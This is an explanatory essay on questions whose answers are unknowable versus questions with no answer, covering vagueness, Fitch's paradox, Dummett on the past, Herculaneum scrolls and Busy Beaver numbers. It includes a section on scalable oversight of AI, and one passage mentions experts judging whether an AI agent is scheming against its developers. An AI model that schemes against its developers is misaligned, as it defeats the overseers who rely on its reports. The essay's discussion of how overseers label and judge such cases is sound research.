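# Unknowable answers and questions with no answer: how to tell them apart, and why AI oversight must

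## What is the difference between an unknowable answer and no answer?

Some questions have a right answer that nobody can find out, while others have no right answer, so more evidence wouldn't supply one. Philosophers have long argued over which questions belong to which kind. People who train and check AI systems also have to sort these questions, because neither kind gives them anything to check an answer against.

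The philosopher Cian Dorr (2003) begins *Vagueness Without Ignorance* with two questions that most people would decline to answer with a plain yes or no. Is there intelligent life on other planets in our galaxy? Is a glass that is two-thirds full pretty full? People hold back on the first question because they don't know the answer, and someone with all the relevant facts would answer at once. Dorr thinks ignorance is not why they hold back on the second, and that even someone who knew the exact water level would not want to say yes or no.

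Dorr then changes only the question, keeping the glass and the respondent's eyesight the same. The respondent can see the glass just well enough to know that it is between 60 and 70 per cent full. A questioner who cannot see it asks her about it, and she wants above all not to mislead him. If he asks whether the glass is at least 65 per cent full, she should say "I don't know". "Yes" or "no" would be a guess, and even a correct guess would mislead him, because he would conclude that her eyesight is sharper than it is or that the level is well away from 65 per cent. If he asks whether the glass is pretty full, "yes" would make him expect more water than there is and "no" would make him expect less. But "I don't know" would mislead him too, because he would think that she cannot see the glass very well. She does better to say "around two-thirds full", "sort of" or "it's a borderline case".

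People can be reluctant to say yes or no even when a question has an answer. In another of Dorr's cases, someone asks whether there is water in a glass that holds a few drops. A bare "yes" would be true but misleading. Dorr uses these contrasts to build a theory of vagueness that opposes the common view that nobody can know whether a borderline glass is pretty full, but one can accept what he reports about the replies without accepting the theory.

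### The terms

A *determinate* question has a right answer, whether or not anyone can find it. "How many coins are in this jar?" is determinate even before anyone opens the jar. An answer is *unknown* to a group of people if none of them knows it. For example, the name of a woman who left her umbrella on a train is unknown to the lost-property clerk but known to her husband.

An answer is *unknowable* when it exists but a stated group of inquirers, or any inquirer, cannot find it out. For example, nobody using household methods can find out how many raindrops hit the roof last night. A claim that an answer is unknowable needs to specify to whom and by what means, and people who leave these out often disagree only because they have different inquirers or methods in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates why the means matter with a boy whose mother cannot tell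 by looking whether he is obese. She can work out his body mass index, and if that leaves the matter open, she can consult a weight-for-height chart. He is a borderline case relative to each method that fails to settle the matter. He is an absolute borderline case only if no possible method could settle it, and then we suspect that the problem lies in the concept of obesity rather than in the methods.

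A statement can be true even if nobody could ever know it. Frederic Fitch published a proof of this in 1963, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch's Paradox of Knowability* (2002) sets it out. Suppose the number of raindrops in a storm was even and nobody ever knows this. Then the statement "the number was even and nobody ever knows it" is true, but nobody could know it. Anyone who did would have to know that the number was even, which would make the second half false. So if there is a truth that nobody ever learns, there is another that nobody could learn. Philosophers who hold that every truth is knowable have tried to block the proof, some of them by changing the logic, but they have not agreed on where it goes wrong.

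A question has *no fact of the matter*, or is indeterminate, if nothing in the world or in our language makes one answer right. Barnett (2003), in *On the Possibility of Indeterminacy*, gives the example of how many clouds are in the sky. The arrangement of water droplets seems to settle that there are some clouds, but not how many.

Two principles of logic make this last idea harder to hold than it looks. *Excluded middle* is the law that "p or not p" holds for every statement p, so either the kettle is on or it is not. *Bivalence* is the claim that every statement is either true or false. *Bivalence and Determinacy* (Rumfitt, 2018) traces a short argument from excluded middle to bivalence back to Aristotle. Someone who says that things are a certain way speaks truly if they are that way, and falsely if they are not. By excluded middle, the kettle is on or it is not. If it is, anyone who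 says that it is on speaks truly, and if it is not, she speaks falsely. So what she says is true or false.

Rumfitt objects that this works only if there is one thing that she said. If several readings of her words are equally legitimate, he counts her statement as true only if things are as described on every reading, and as false only if they are so on none. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness gives a useful riddle: if you cut one head off a two-headed man, have you decapitated him? You have if the word means removing a head, but not if it means making someone headless, and past usage doesn't settle which meaning is right. "He has been decapitated or he has not" holds on both readings, but "he has been decapitated" holds on only one, so by Rumfitt's definitions the second statement is neither true nor false. His account therefore keeps excluded middle but gives up bivalence. The general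 view that truth is truth on every acceptable interpretation is called supervaluationism. Field (1998), in a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, called it perhaps the most widely accepted approach to vague and indeterminate language.

The last term is *determinately*, a word that marks a statement as settled and not merely true on some acceptable reading. A person with billions in Swiss bank accounts is determinately rich. Joe, who is comfortably off, may be neither determinately rich nor determinately not rich. Philosophers need the word because of an argument that the philosopher Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, credits mainly to Timothy Williamson:

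1. Joe is rich or Joe is not rich.
2. If Joe is rich, it is a determinate fact that he is rich; if he is not rich, it is a determinate fact that he is not.
3. So there is a determinate fact about whether Joe is rich.

The argument doesn't depend on Joe or on money, so if it is sound, every question has a determinate answer, including how many clouds there are. Someone who wants to keep indeterminate questions has to give up a premise. A supervaluationist can give up the second, and say that being rich does not guarantee being determinately rich. Field later gave up the first. In *No fact of the matter* (2003), he argued that we can maintain the idea of a question without a determinate answer only if we reject excluded middle, which then obliged him to work out a new logic with a new account of "if". Both responses have drawbacks, which is the main reason the phrase "there is no fact of the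 matter" is still in dispute.

### Words, world or knowledge

Suppose nobody can settle whether Joe is rich. Eklund (2011), in *Being Metaphysically Unsettled*, sorts the possible explanations by where they locate the source of the problem.

The indefiniteness may lie in our words. David Lewis, in a passage Eklund quotes, uses the example of the Australian outback. He thought there were many regions with different edges, rather than a single region with a fuzzy edge, and that nobody has bothered to choose one of them as what "outback" refers to. He concluded that "Vagueness is semantic indecision". Barnes and Williams (2009), in *A theory of metaphysical indeterminacy*, put the idea more exactly: it is indefinite whether P if P is true on some interpretations of our language that respect the clear cases and the conceptual truths, and false on others. For example, one such interpretation might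 count a glass as "pretty full" from 60 per cent and another from 70. Both count a brimming glass as pretty full and an empty one as not, but they disagree about a glass that is two-thirds full.

The indeterminacy may instead lie in the world. In that case, the question would stay unsettled even if speakers made every word in it precise. Eklund notes that the usual candidates come from quantum physics and the idea that the future is open, and these need not involve vague words. Barnes and Williams take such indeterminacy, if it exists, to be a basic feature of reality, so they offer no deeper account of it. They also keep both excluded middle and bivalence. On their view, there are just two ways for things to be, p and not-p, and it is unsettled which obtains. So a person can accept that every statement is true or false and still believe that some questions have no determinate answer. Some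 philosophers say they cannot understand the idea of indeterminacy in the world. Eklund suspects that they have confused indeterminacy with vagueness, and he finds an open future intelligible whether or not the future is open.

The remaining diagnosis puts the source in our knowledge. On this view, there is an exact point at which a glass becomes pretty full, but we cannot find it. Barnes and Williams summarise Williamson's version, which relies on the idea that a belief is knowledge only if it could not easily have been wrong. The cut-off depends on fine details of how people use the phrase. Slightly different usage would have moved it, so a person who happened to place it correctly could easily have been wrong.

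If this diagnosis is right, "Is it pretty full?" is like "Is it at least 65 per cent full?" in having a right answer that the respondent doesn't know. A person who knew every fact, including the one about the cut-off, would simply say yes or no. Eklund remarks that "epistemic indeterminacy" may therefore be the wrong name for a kind of ignorance, although he allows that for many purposes the dispute is only about a word. Barnes and Williams avoid the dispute by using "indefinite" as the neutral term and keeping "indeterminate" for cases where the indefiniteness does not come from limits on our knowledge.

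Field thinks that much more than a word is at stake. In the paper with the argument about Joe, he calls the epistemic diagnosis "beyond belief" because it blurs a distinction that science depends on, between what is factual but unverifiable and what is not factual at all. Hendrik Lorentz and Albert Einstein agreed that no one could verify whether two events, too far apart for light to pass between them in time, happened at the same absolute moment. They disagreed about whether there was a fact about it, and almost everyone has taken that to be a real disagreement. Field adds that, in a universe whose laws leave room for chance, some details of a black hole's interior would be factual but impossible ever to find out, and he cannot believe that Joe's being rich is like that. The physics establishes that the distinction makes sense, but not which side of it "rich" falls on. For that, Field relies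 on how implausible a hidden fact about Joe would be.

### Look-alikes

An unsolved problem can seem to have an unknowable answer, or no answer at all, when its answer is merely unknown. Detectives were sometimes stuck when a suspect had an identical twin, until they learned that identical twins have different fingerprints. People ask where a snake's tail begins as if the question obviously had no answer, but the tail begins where the rib cage ends. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness, which gives both examples, concludes that people stop looking too early when they wrongly decide that a question has no answer.

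An ambiguous question may have an ordinary answer once the speaker clarifies it. "Child" can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring, and the speaker can say which she meant. She cannot remove vagueness in the same way. "Anyone under eighteen" was never one of the literal meanings of "child", and intending it does not make it one, so if she insists on that cut-off, she is using the word in a special way. Missing details can be supplied, just as ambiguity can be clarified. For example, someone who asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 milligrams per kilogram needs to add the dog's weight.

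The last look-alike is the question with a false presupposition, something untrue that the asker takes for granted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the standard case, "The King of France is bald". Bertrand Russell held that the sentence is false because it includes the claim that France has a king. P. F. Strawson replied that it has no truth value. Such presuppositions survive when a statement becomes a question. Someone who asks whether it was the knave that stole the tarts still assumes that there was a knave and that somebody stole the tarts. On Strawson's view, "Is the King of France bald?" has neither a true yes nor a true no, which brings it close to the indeterminate cases. Unlike those cases, it fails because of a known fact, that France has no king, and a helpful reply would say so.

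### Overseers and labels

An *overseer* is the person, model or procedure that judges an AI system's answers. A *label* is the answer recorded as correct, which developers use to train or score the system. A teacher marking from an answer key is an overseer with labels. Often the overseer knows less than the system does. The study of how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger system is usually called scalable oversight, as in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Much of that work uses oversight to produce training signals. In one method, developers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one.

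If such an overseer sees the glass no better than the respondent does, she cannot label either of Dorr's two questions about it. She cannot label "at least 65 per cent full" because she cannot read the level, and she cannot label "pretty full" because that question has no answer. Both rows in the data file have the same empty field, but a closer look at the glass would let her fill in only the first. Dorr considers an exam in which the examiner sees the glass as well as the candidate does. If the candidate answers "yes" to "pretty full", the examiner will not mark her right, but will doubt either her judgement of water levels or her English.

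Tests of whether language models know when to hold back separate some of these cases but not others. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets and listed six situations in which a model should abstain, meaning decline to give a definite answer. Five are false premises, missing context, unclear intent, questions that depend on personal viewpoint, and questions on which the model's information is out of date. The sixth, "answer unknown", covers questions that have no documented, commonly agreed answer and would stay unanswerable even with further details. Whether there is life elsewhere in the galaxy and how many clouds there are both fit that description. Each item's label records whether abstaining is appropriate, but not whether the answer is out of reach or does not exist. *Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) defines an unanswerable question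 in nearly the same words as the "answer unknown" category.

Training rewards can also obscure the difference. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) train models on mathematics problems with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and a preset amount in between for "I don't know". This suits the problems they studied, which all have answers. On the two glass questions, the same scheme would give "I don't know" the same reward both times, even though it is the wrong response to one of them.

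Human judges do not remove the difficulty. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that most current scalable oversight methods break a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a single person can judge each one clearly and correctly. Experts will disagree on some of the smaller tasks, such as judging how relevant a given experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming (secretly working against its developers). Two experts might disagree on this because the evidence about the agent is thin, or because "relevant", like "pretty full", has no settled threshold. An overseer who has only their verdicts cannot tell which reason applies.

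## Does a fact about the past survive the loss of all its evidence?

Suppose a shopkeeper in the Roman town of Herculaneum went to market one morning in AD 70 with some coins in her purse. Nobody counted them. She spent the coins, the purse rotted, and in time everyone who might have remembered that morning died. How many coins did she have?

Most people would say that the question has a right answer but that nobody can find it out. These two claims need separate arguments. Some philosophers have denied that there is still a fact about the number once every trace of it has gone. And people have sometimes been wrong to declare other facts about the past out of reach.

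### Why the number seems fixed

A realist about the past holds that the state of the world that morning settles the answer. Each coin was either in the purse or not, and nothing that happened afterwards can change that. (Romans sometimes cut coins in half for small change, so suppose she carried only whole ones.) On this view, people use evidence to find out the number, but the evidence doesn't make it what it was.

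Realists often support this with an imaginary witness. Someone standing next to the shopkeeper could have asked her to empty the purse and counted, say, eleven coins. Counting would not have changed the number of coins, so there were eleven whether or not anyone counted. The question of how many clouds were in the sky that morning is different, because even a witness with perfect eyesight would not have known what number to report.

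A realist need not think it was inevitable that the purse held eleven coins. The shopkeeper might have picked up one more on her way out. Woleński (2018), in *Is the Past Determined (Necessary)?*, argues that we don't have to treat the past as necessary merely because nobody can change it. Casimir III of Poland could have had a son who succeeded him, and supposing that he did involves no contradiction.

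### Could the number have vanished?

One argument for the opposite view starts with statements about the future. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jan Łukasiewicz* (2014), the Polish logician came to accept Aristotle's idea that a statement about an undecided future event may be neither true nor false until the time of the event. This led him to invent logics with more values than true and false. Suppose a future event is a fact today only if something today already fixes it. If the same holds for the past, a past event is a fact today only if something today still fixes it, such as a memory, a document or a mark. Once the last effect of the eleven coins had disappeared, it would no longer be a fact that there had been eleven, only one possibility among several.

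The realist will deny that past and future are alike in this respect, since the walk to market has taken place and next year's weather has not. But the British philosopher Michael Dummett reached a similar position without relying on that likeness. People learn what a statement means by learning what would justify them in asserting it, so, he thought, truth cannot be wholly separate from justification. On this view, which Moretti calls justificationism in *Dummett and the Problem of the Vanishing Past*, a statement is true if and only if there is something that would justify asserting it. If nothing would justify either the statement or its denial, it is neither true nor false, and bivalence fails.

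In *The Reality of the Past* (1969), Dummett worked out that, on this view, a statement about the past can be true only because of traces that exist now. Moretti illustrates this with the statement that a dinosaur once stood at a certain spot. If someone finds a fossil there, the statement counts as true. If someone then loses the fossil and everyone forgets about it, nothing is left to make the statement true, so the justificationist can no longer count the dinosaur's visit as part of reality. Dummett found this repugnant. In a later paper he described such events as "expunged, not merely from our knowledge, but from reality itself".

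The justificationist has to give up bivalence for statements about the past, and also the idea that once something has happened, it remains true that it happened. If the shopkeeper owed money and burned the only record, and everyone forgot the debt, it would no longer be a fact that she had owed it. The realist has to accept that people understand statements whose truth they may have no way of recognising, and has to explain how they learned to. Dummett thought realists had no good explanation.

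Dummett nevertheless tried, in a 2004 book and a 2005 paper, to avoid the conclusion that a fact about the past is lost with its evidence. One of his reasons came from logic. Leonhard Euler proved that nobody could cross all seven bridges of Königsberg without crossing at least one of them twice. Dummett imagines an observer at each bridge who goes home as soon as he has seen a certain walker cross it, and who later reports the crossing but not the time. The reports establish that the walker crossed every bridge. It follows that he crossed some bridge twice, yet nobody saw a second crossing, and nobody can tell from the reports which bridge it was. If a statement were true only when people now had the means of verifying it, a valid argument could lead from a true premise to a conclusion that is not true. So Dummett widened truth to cover what people could have verified at the time. On his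 account, a report of an observable event is true if and only if an observer at the right place and time would have observed it.

This sounds like the realist's witness, but Dummett thought a hypothetical witness settled less than the realist claims. If someone were to add up a column of figures that nobody has added, the result would be definite, because each step of the procedure fixes the next. But if someone were to go to a place and look, what she saw would depend on what was there. Assuming a definite truth about what she would have seen therefore assumes that the world was already definite, which is the point in dispute. A justificationist can agree that anyone who counted the shopkeeper's coins would have arrived at some number, and still deny that there is a particular number she would have arrived at. The witness illustrates what the realist believes, but gives no reason to believe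 it to someone who doesn't already.

While an event is going on and anyone could check, Dummett allows us to say that it is either happening or not, whether or not we look. So on the morning itself, anyone in the shop could have said that the number of coins in the purse was determinately odd or even. Once the moment has passed, he thinks, we have no right to say in general that a statement about the past is determinately true or false.

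Moretti argues that the past still vanishes on the revised view, because any grounds we have for saying what a witness would have seen usually consist of present evidence. In his example, a man comes home to a dead parrot on the couch and feathers in the cat's claws, so he has good grounds for saying that anyone in the room would have seen the cat kill the parrot. Then the man tidies up, the cat cleans its claws, and everybody forgets. Without those grounds, the justificationist can no longer say that there is a definite truth about what a witness would have seen. Dummett could avoid this by appealing to an observer who knows everything and forgets nothing, but Moretti doubts that he would want to, because Dummett's theory was about what statements mean to beings with limited powers, like us.

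Nobody has proved the justificationist wrong. But Dummett spent years trying to escape this consequence of his own theory, and if Moretti is right, he failed. That seems a good reason to side with the realist about the purse.

### What Fitch's proof adds

If there is a number, Fitch's argument about the raindrops might seem to help settle whether it is unknowable, because the argument also applies to the purse. An anonymous referee sent Fitch the earliest version of the argument in 1945. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, researchers identified the referee sixty years later as the logician Alonzo Church.

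Let p be the statement "the purse held eleven coins", and let Kp mean that someone, at some time, knows that p. The proof needs two assumptions: anyone who knows "A and B" knows A and knows B, and nobody can know something false.

1. Suppose that p is true and nobody ever knows it: p and not-Kp.
2. Suppose, to see what follows, that someone knows the whole of line 1: K(p and not-Kp).
3. Then she knows each half: Kp, and K(not-Kp).
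4. Nobody can know something false, so the second half of line 3 gives not-Kp.
5. Lines 3 and 4 together give Kp and not-Kp, which is a contradiction.
6. So nobody knows line 1. The reasoning from line 2 to line 5 used only logic and the two assumptions, so this is no accident: it is impossible for anyone to know line 1.
7. Line 1 is therefore a truth that nobody could know.

Someone who holds that every truth is knowable has to deny, for every statement p, that p is true but never known. In ordinary logic, it follows that every truth is known by someone at some time, which is absurd.

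The proof shows very little about the purse. The unknowable truth in line 7 is the combined statement that there were eleven coins and nobody ever knows it. The shopkeeper could easily have learned that there were eleven coins by tipping out the purse, and the combined statement would then have been false. The proof also doesn't depend on the loss of evidence, since it works just as well for a box in someone's kitchen that nobody ever opens. The encyclopedia uses the phrase "structural unknowability" for cases like this, where logic alone makes the truth unknowable.

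The proof does trouble philosophers who tie truth to knowability. In 2001, Dummett replied that only basic statements must be knowable if true, and he defined the truth of complex statements in terms of them. Neil Tennant limited the requirement to statements that someone could know without contradiction. Both restrictions exclude the combined statement. A simple report like "the purse held eleven coins" presumably satisfies both, so Fitch's proof leaves the dispute over the purse unchanged.

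Timothy Williamson offered these philosophers another way out, adopting intuitionistic logic. This logic does not allow the step from "it is not the case that not-p" to p, which is needed to derive the conclusion that every truth is known. But even in this logic, the principle that all truths are knowable implies that if nobody ever knows that p, then not-p. Nobody ever knows that the purse held eleven coins, so it did not hold eleven. The same reasoning rules out every other number, although the shopkeeper certainly had some coins. To avoid this result, the intuitionist cannot say, for each number, that nobody ever knows that the purse held it. He can say only that not every such statement gets decided. This restriction is odd, because everyone who could have counted the coins has been dead for nineteen centuries.

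### Lost facts that came back

The claim that nobody can find out the number is therefore true only if no trace survives from which anyone could work it out. People have claimed that no trace survived in other cases and been proved wrong when somebody noticed one.

The colour of dinosaurs is the best-known case among philosophers. Derek Turner had predicted that scientists would not work it out. His prediction was reasonable. According to Scientific American's *Fossil Pigments Reveal the True Colors of Dinosaurs*, scientists assumed for decades that pigments hardly ever survive fossilisation, and the few known examples came from invertebrates. Artists guessed, some painting dinosaurs in drab reptile browns and others in the colours of tropical birds.

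Melanin, a pigment that colours hair, skin and feathers, sits inside tiny bodies called melanosomes. The Scientist's *Debate on Dinosaur Colors Persists After 15 Years* describes how the palaeontologist Jakob Vinther decided to study melanosomes instead of the pigment itself, though even his supervisor was unconvinced. He searched for fossils of body parts that contain melanosomes in living animals, such as feathers, and used published studies to learn what melanosomes look like in those animals. In living birds, long, sausage-shaped melanosomes tend to go with black and grey feathers, and rounder ones with reddish-brown. Someone who finds melanosomes in a fossil feather can therefore infer a colour from their shape without finding any of the original pigment.

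Vinther and his colleagues published on fossil feathers in 2008, and researchers soon applied their method to dinosaurs. The Natural History Museum of Utah's *DinoFest in Living Color* lists some feathered dinosaurs with a dark sheen like a raven's and others with red-and-white striped tails. Scientists have also used the method on exceptionally preserved skin, and found that the horned dinosaur *Psittacosaurus* and the armoured *Borealopelta* were darker above and lighter below, as camouflage. The method depends on melanin, so it would miss colours from other pigments, and researchers still disagree about some of the reconstructions.

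In *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, Turner (2015) examines why his bet failed. He argues that the episode matters less than it might seem to the wider debate about how much historical scientists can find out. He also asks when it is rational to predict that scientists will never answer a question, and finds it hard to state a policy that would have ruled out his bet without being too conservative. For example, a rule against ever calling a fact about the past unknowable would have prevented his mistake, but it would also stop anyone from saying that the fact about the coins in the shopkeeper's purse is unknowable, which it very probably is.

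The second case comes from the shopkeeper's own town. When Vesuvius buried Herculaneum in AD 79, the heat turned a villa's library of papyrus scrolls into something like charcoal. Kolirin (2026), in *Papyrus scroll burnt to a crisp during Vesuvius eruption deciphered*, reports that scholars have tried to open the scrolls with weights, chemicals and gases, often damaging or destroying them. One scroll, catalogued as PHerc. 1667, lost its outer layers this way. Scholars who opened part of it in the 1980s could see a few isolated letters and gave it a readability score of zero.

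In June 2026 a team announced that it had read all that is left of a Herculaneum scroll. The researchers scanned the closed roll with high-resolution X-rays, traced the wound sheet through the scan, flattened it on a computer, and used machine learning to bring out the faint ink (Vesuvius Challenge, *An entire Herculaneum scroll has been read for the first time*, 2026). They recovered about 1.4 metres of papyrus with the lower parts of around twenty-two columns of Greek (Archaeology Magazine's *Entire Carbonized Herculaneum Scroll Virtually Unwrapped* (2026) gives twenty). The text is a work on ethics, probably Stoic. Its last surviving column names Aristocreon, a nephew and pupil of the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, which helps date it to the second century BC.

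A model trained to detect ink might also detect ink that is not there, so the result needs a check. The team has one for a different scroll, PHerc. Paris 4, part of which contestants read in 2023. A sharper scan has since made the ink in that scroll directly visible, and Vesuvius Challenge reports that it matches the 2023 reading exactly. The same project carried out the check, but it used better data and would have exposed an invented text.

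Progress since then has been slow and piecemeal. *Writing seen in PHerc. 306B, for the first time in 2000 years* (Henderson and Nicolardi, November 2026) described the first text from another scroll. For almost a month the papyrologists could agree on only eight letters. They took the faint marks that followed for either a mu or a nu, the Greek M and N. Then two contestants, Liam Warner and Nicola Bodill, submitted a slightly clearer image, which showed a diagonal stroke that nobody had seen before. The marks were an alpha and an iota, which together can look much like either letter in ancient capitals. The phrase probably means "that which is in itself desirable". There was a right answer throughout that month, though it was neither of the letters the experts had proposed, and they had no way to choose between several plausible readings of the same image.

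### Which processes destroy the evidence

It is safer to call a past fact unknowable because of how its traces disappeared than because present instruments can't detect them. Sober and Steel (2013) study this in *Time and Knowability in Evolutionary Processes* using mutual information, which measures how much knowing the present state of something reduces uncertainty about its past state. It is zero when the two states are independent. They draw on two mathematical results that apply beyond evolution. One is the data processing inequality. If the past affects the present only through some stage in between, the present cannot contain more information about the past than that stage did. The other is the convergence theorem for Markov chains, which are processes where the next step depends only on the current state. Under fairly mild conditions, such a process settles into the same long-run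 pattern wherever it started, so information about its starting state is gradually lost.

Suppose the shopkeeper had recorded only whether her number of coins was odd or even, and scribes then copied the record in turn, each making an error one time in ten. After n copies, the chance that the latest copy is right is ½ + ½ × 0.8ⁿ. That is 90 per cent after one copy, 66 per cent after five, and 50.6 per cent after twenty, which is hardly better than guessing. The chance never falls to exactly 50 per cent, so a little information always remains. A scribe who tossed a fair coin instead of reading the page would destroy all of it. With a hundred independent lines of five copies each, the answer given by most of the final copies would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a single line.

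Evolution follows a similar pattern, with organisms in place of copies. Sober and Steel use the Moran process, a standard model of a population of fixed size, to show that some evolutionary processes destroy information about the past faster than others. They connect this with Darwin's principle that adaptive similarities are poor evidence of common ancestry, while neutral or harmful ones are better. Sharks and dolphins both have streamlined bodies because that shape suits fast swimmers. Natural selection produced the same shape from different starting points, so the shape is a poor guide to what their ancestors looked like. Sober and Steel also work out how branching in a family tree affects what we can learn about the past from the present.

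The same reasoning distinguishes the scroll from the purse. The eruption made the text of PHerc. 1667 illegible, but ink and bare papyrus remained different enough for a later scan to tell them apart. The people who tried to open the scroll did more lasting harm, because the outer layers broke up and the writing on them was lost. Unless another copy turns up, that part of the book is gone. The shopkeeper's coins went into a stallholder's till with everyone else's. If the till held 200 coins that evening, the shopkeeper might have put in 11 and the other customers 189, or she might have put in 12 and the others 188. No examination of the till could have distinguished these two cases.

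Even so, information about the number may still exist in the universe as a whole. If the basic laws of physics are deterministic in both directions, two different pasts never lead to exactly the same present, so the complete state of the world today still fixes how many coins there were. Nobody could collect the scattered light and heat needed to work out the number, so it would be unknowable to humans. But because its effects would remain, even someone who thinks a past event stops being a fact when its effects run out would have to accept that the number is still a fact.

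## Do mathematical statements that the axioms cannot settle have answers?

Nobody can lose the evidence for a mathematical answer the way people lost the evidence about the shopkeeper's coins, because anyone can repeat a calculation. But mathematicians can show that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the assumptions they usually start from. Whether such a statement still has an answer depends on what kind of statement it is.

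### Axioms, proofs and models

An *axiom* is a statement that mathematicians accept without proof as a starting point. A *proof* is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows by logic from earlier ones. Peano arithmetic is a standard list of axioms for the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of its principles is induction, which lets us conclude that every number has a property if 0 has it and the next number has it whenever a given number does. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, is a standard list of axioms for sets, which are collections of things. Mathematicians can express almost all of mathematics in terms of sets. ZF with the axiom of choice added is called ZFC, and most mathematicians treat it as the standard.

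A *model* of some axioms is a structure in which they are all true. Suppose the axioms are about people in a room: nobody is taller than herself, and if Ann is taller than Bea and Bea is taller than Cat, then Ann is taller than Cat. Any room of people is a model of these axioms. The statement "one person is taller than everyone else here" is true in a room where one person is 180 cm tall and the rest are 170 cm, and false in a room where the two tallest people are exactly the same height. Whatever we prove from the axioms holds in every model, so we can neither prove nor refute this statement from them, which means it is *independent* of the axioms.

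A particular room either has a tallest person or doesn't, even if a set of axioms leaves the question open because it fits many rooms. So when axioms cannot settle a mathematical statement, we need to ask whether mathematicians are talking about one particular structure, which their axioms describe incompletely, or whether nothing singles out one structure among the many that fit.

Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof, with a later improvement by J. Barkley Rosser, shows that a list of axioms for arithmetic cannot be complete if it is consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from it, and a computer could print it out. The proof gives a recipe for building, from any such list, an arithmetical statement that is independent of it. Gödel also showed that nobody can prove from such a list that the list itself is consistent.

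Some people argue that the continuum hypothesis, a claim about infinite sets, has no answer simply because it is independent of ZFC. Warren and Waxman (2016), in *A metasemantic challenge for mathematical determinacy*, compare this with the same argument about the Rosser sentence for Peano arithmetic, which is roughly the claim that if this very claim has a proof, its negation has a shorter one. The Rosser sentence is independent of Peano arithmetic, yet hardly anyone concludes that it has no answer. Many people reasonably think it is true, because it has no proof, and a claim about what follows if it has one therefore cannot be false. So independence from a standard list of axioms is not enough to show that a question has no answer.

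### Statements that a single number could refute

For one large class of statements, we can even infer the answer from independence. One example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (numbers above 1 divisible only by 1 and themselves), as 28 is 5 + 23. Nobody has proved the conjecture or found an exception. *Coq proof of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) describes the general form as a claim that every number passes a certain check, which a computer can finish in finite time for any given number.

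The argument runs as follows.

1. Suppose that Goldbach's conjecture is false.
2. Then some even number N, greater than 2, is not the sum of two primes.
3. Someone could establish this about N by going through every prime below N, subtracting it from N, and finding each time that the remainder is not a prime. This takes a finite number of steps.
4. Each step is elementary arithmetic, which Peano's axioms cover. So the written record of the check is a proof from those axioms that N is an exception, and it refutes the conjecture.
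5. So if the conjecture is false, someone could refute it from Peano's axioms. If nobody could refute it from them, it is true.

So if the Goldbach conjecture is independent of Peano arithmetic, it is true. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because a computer might still find an exception. But anyone who proved it independent would also learn that it is true. Field (1998) writes in *Simpson's query on my response to Silver* that a proof of its independence in a stronger theory we accept would in effect prove the conjecture in that theory.

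Consistency statements have the same form. A written proof stored as a computer file is a string of 0s and 1s, and hence a number. ZF is consistent exactly when no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from its axioms. If ZF were inconsistent, somebody could in principle find such a proof and check it line by line. If ZF is consistent, its consistency is a truth that nobody can prove from ZF itself.

The argument doesn't work for the twin prime conjecture, which says that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. If the conjecture is false, there is a last pair, and mathematicians may have written it down already. But to check that it was the last, someone would have to search endlessly through all the larger numbers. The conjecture could therefore be false without anybody being able to refute it from Peano's axioms. So if someone proved it independent of them,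 we would still not know whether the pairs run out. The question would still have an answer if there is just one definite sequence of whole numbers, because the pairs either run out somewhere along it or they don't.

### The Busy Beaver numbers

Computer scientists have found numbers that seem definite but that nobody can work out from the standard axioms. They involve Turing machines, which are simple imaginary computers. A Turing machine moves along an endless tape of squares, each containing 0 or 1. It has a fixed number of states, and for each state and symbol a rule either makes it halt or determines what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next.

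There are only finitely many machines with n states. If each one starts on a tape full of 0s, some will halt and the rest will run for ever. The Busy Beaver number BB(n), which Tibor Radó defined in 1962, is the largest number of steps any halting machine takes. Anyone who knew BB(n) could tell which machines never halt by running them all for BB(n) steps and seeing which were still running.

The bbchallenge team, an online collaboration, proved in 2024 that BB(5) is 47,176,870. The team wrote the proof in Coq, now called Rocq, a program that checks every step of a proof. One simple technique, spotting machines stuck in loops, accounted for 175,373,810 machines, of which 48,379,711 halt. In *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, Aaronson reported in 2025 that a contributor known as mxdys had shown BB(6) to exceed a tower of ten million 10s, each the exponent of the one below, and had raised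 the bound again about a week later.

Nobody knows the value of BB(6), and nobody has shown that it is independent of the standard axioms. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) listed 1,214 six-state machines in February 2026 whose behaviour remained open. According to the Russian news report *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and Cambridge used the language model Gemini to find exact rules for the behaviour of 11 six-state machines that nobody had documented. They verified the rules in Lean, a proof-checking program similar to Rocq, but still don't know whether any of the 11 halts. If one of them does, running it for long enough would establish that. So if Peano's axioms could not settle whether one of these machines halts, that machine would never halt.

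For larger n there is a proof that ZF cannot supply the value of BB(n). Aaronson explains it in the comments below his post:

1. Build a machine that goes through all possible proofs from the axioms of ZF and halts only if it finds one of 0 = 1.
2. If ZF is consistent, the machine never halts. But nobody can prove this in ZF, because that would amount to proving in ZF that ZF is consistent, which Gödel showed to be impossible.
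3. Suppose that the machine has n states and that someone could prove in ZF that BB(n) is some particular number k.
4. She could then work through the machine's first k steps and show that it was still running. No n-state machine that halts takes more than k steps, so she would have proved in ZF that it never halts.
5. Step 2 rules this out. So if ZF is consistent, there is no number k for which anyone can prove in ZF that BB(n) is k.

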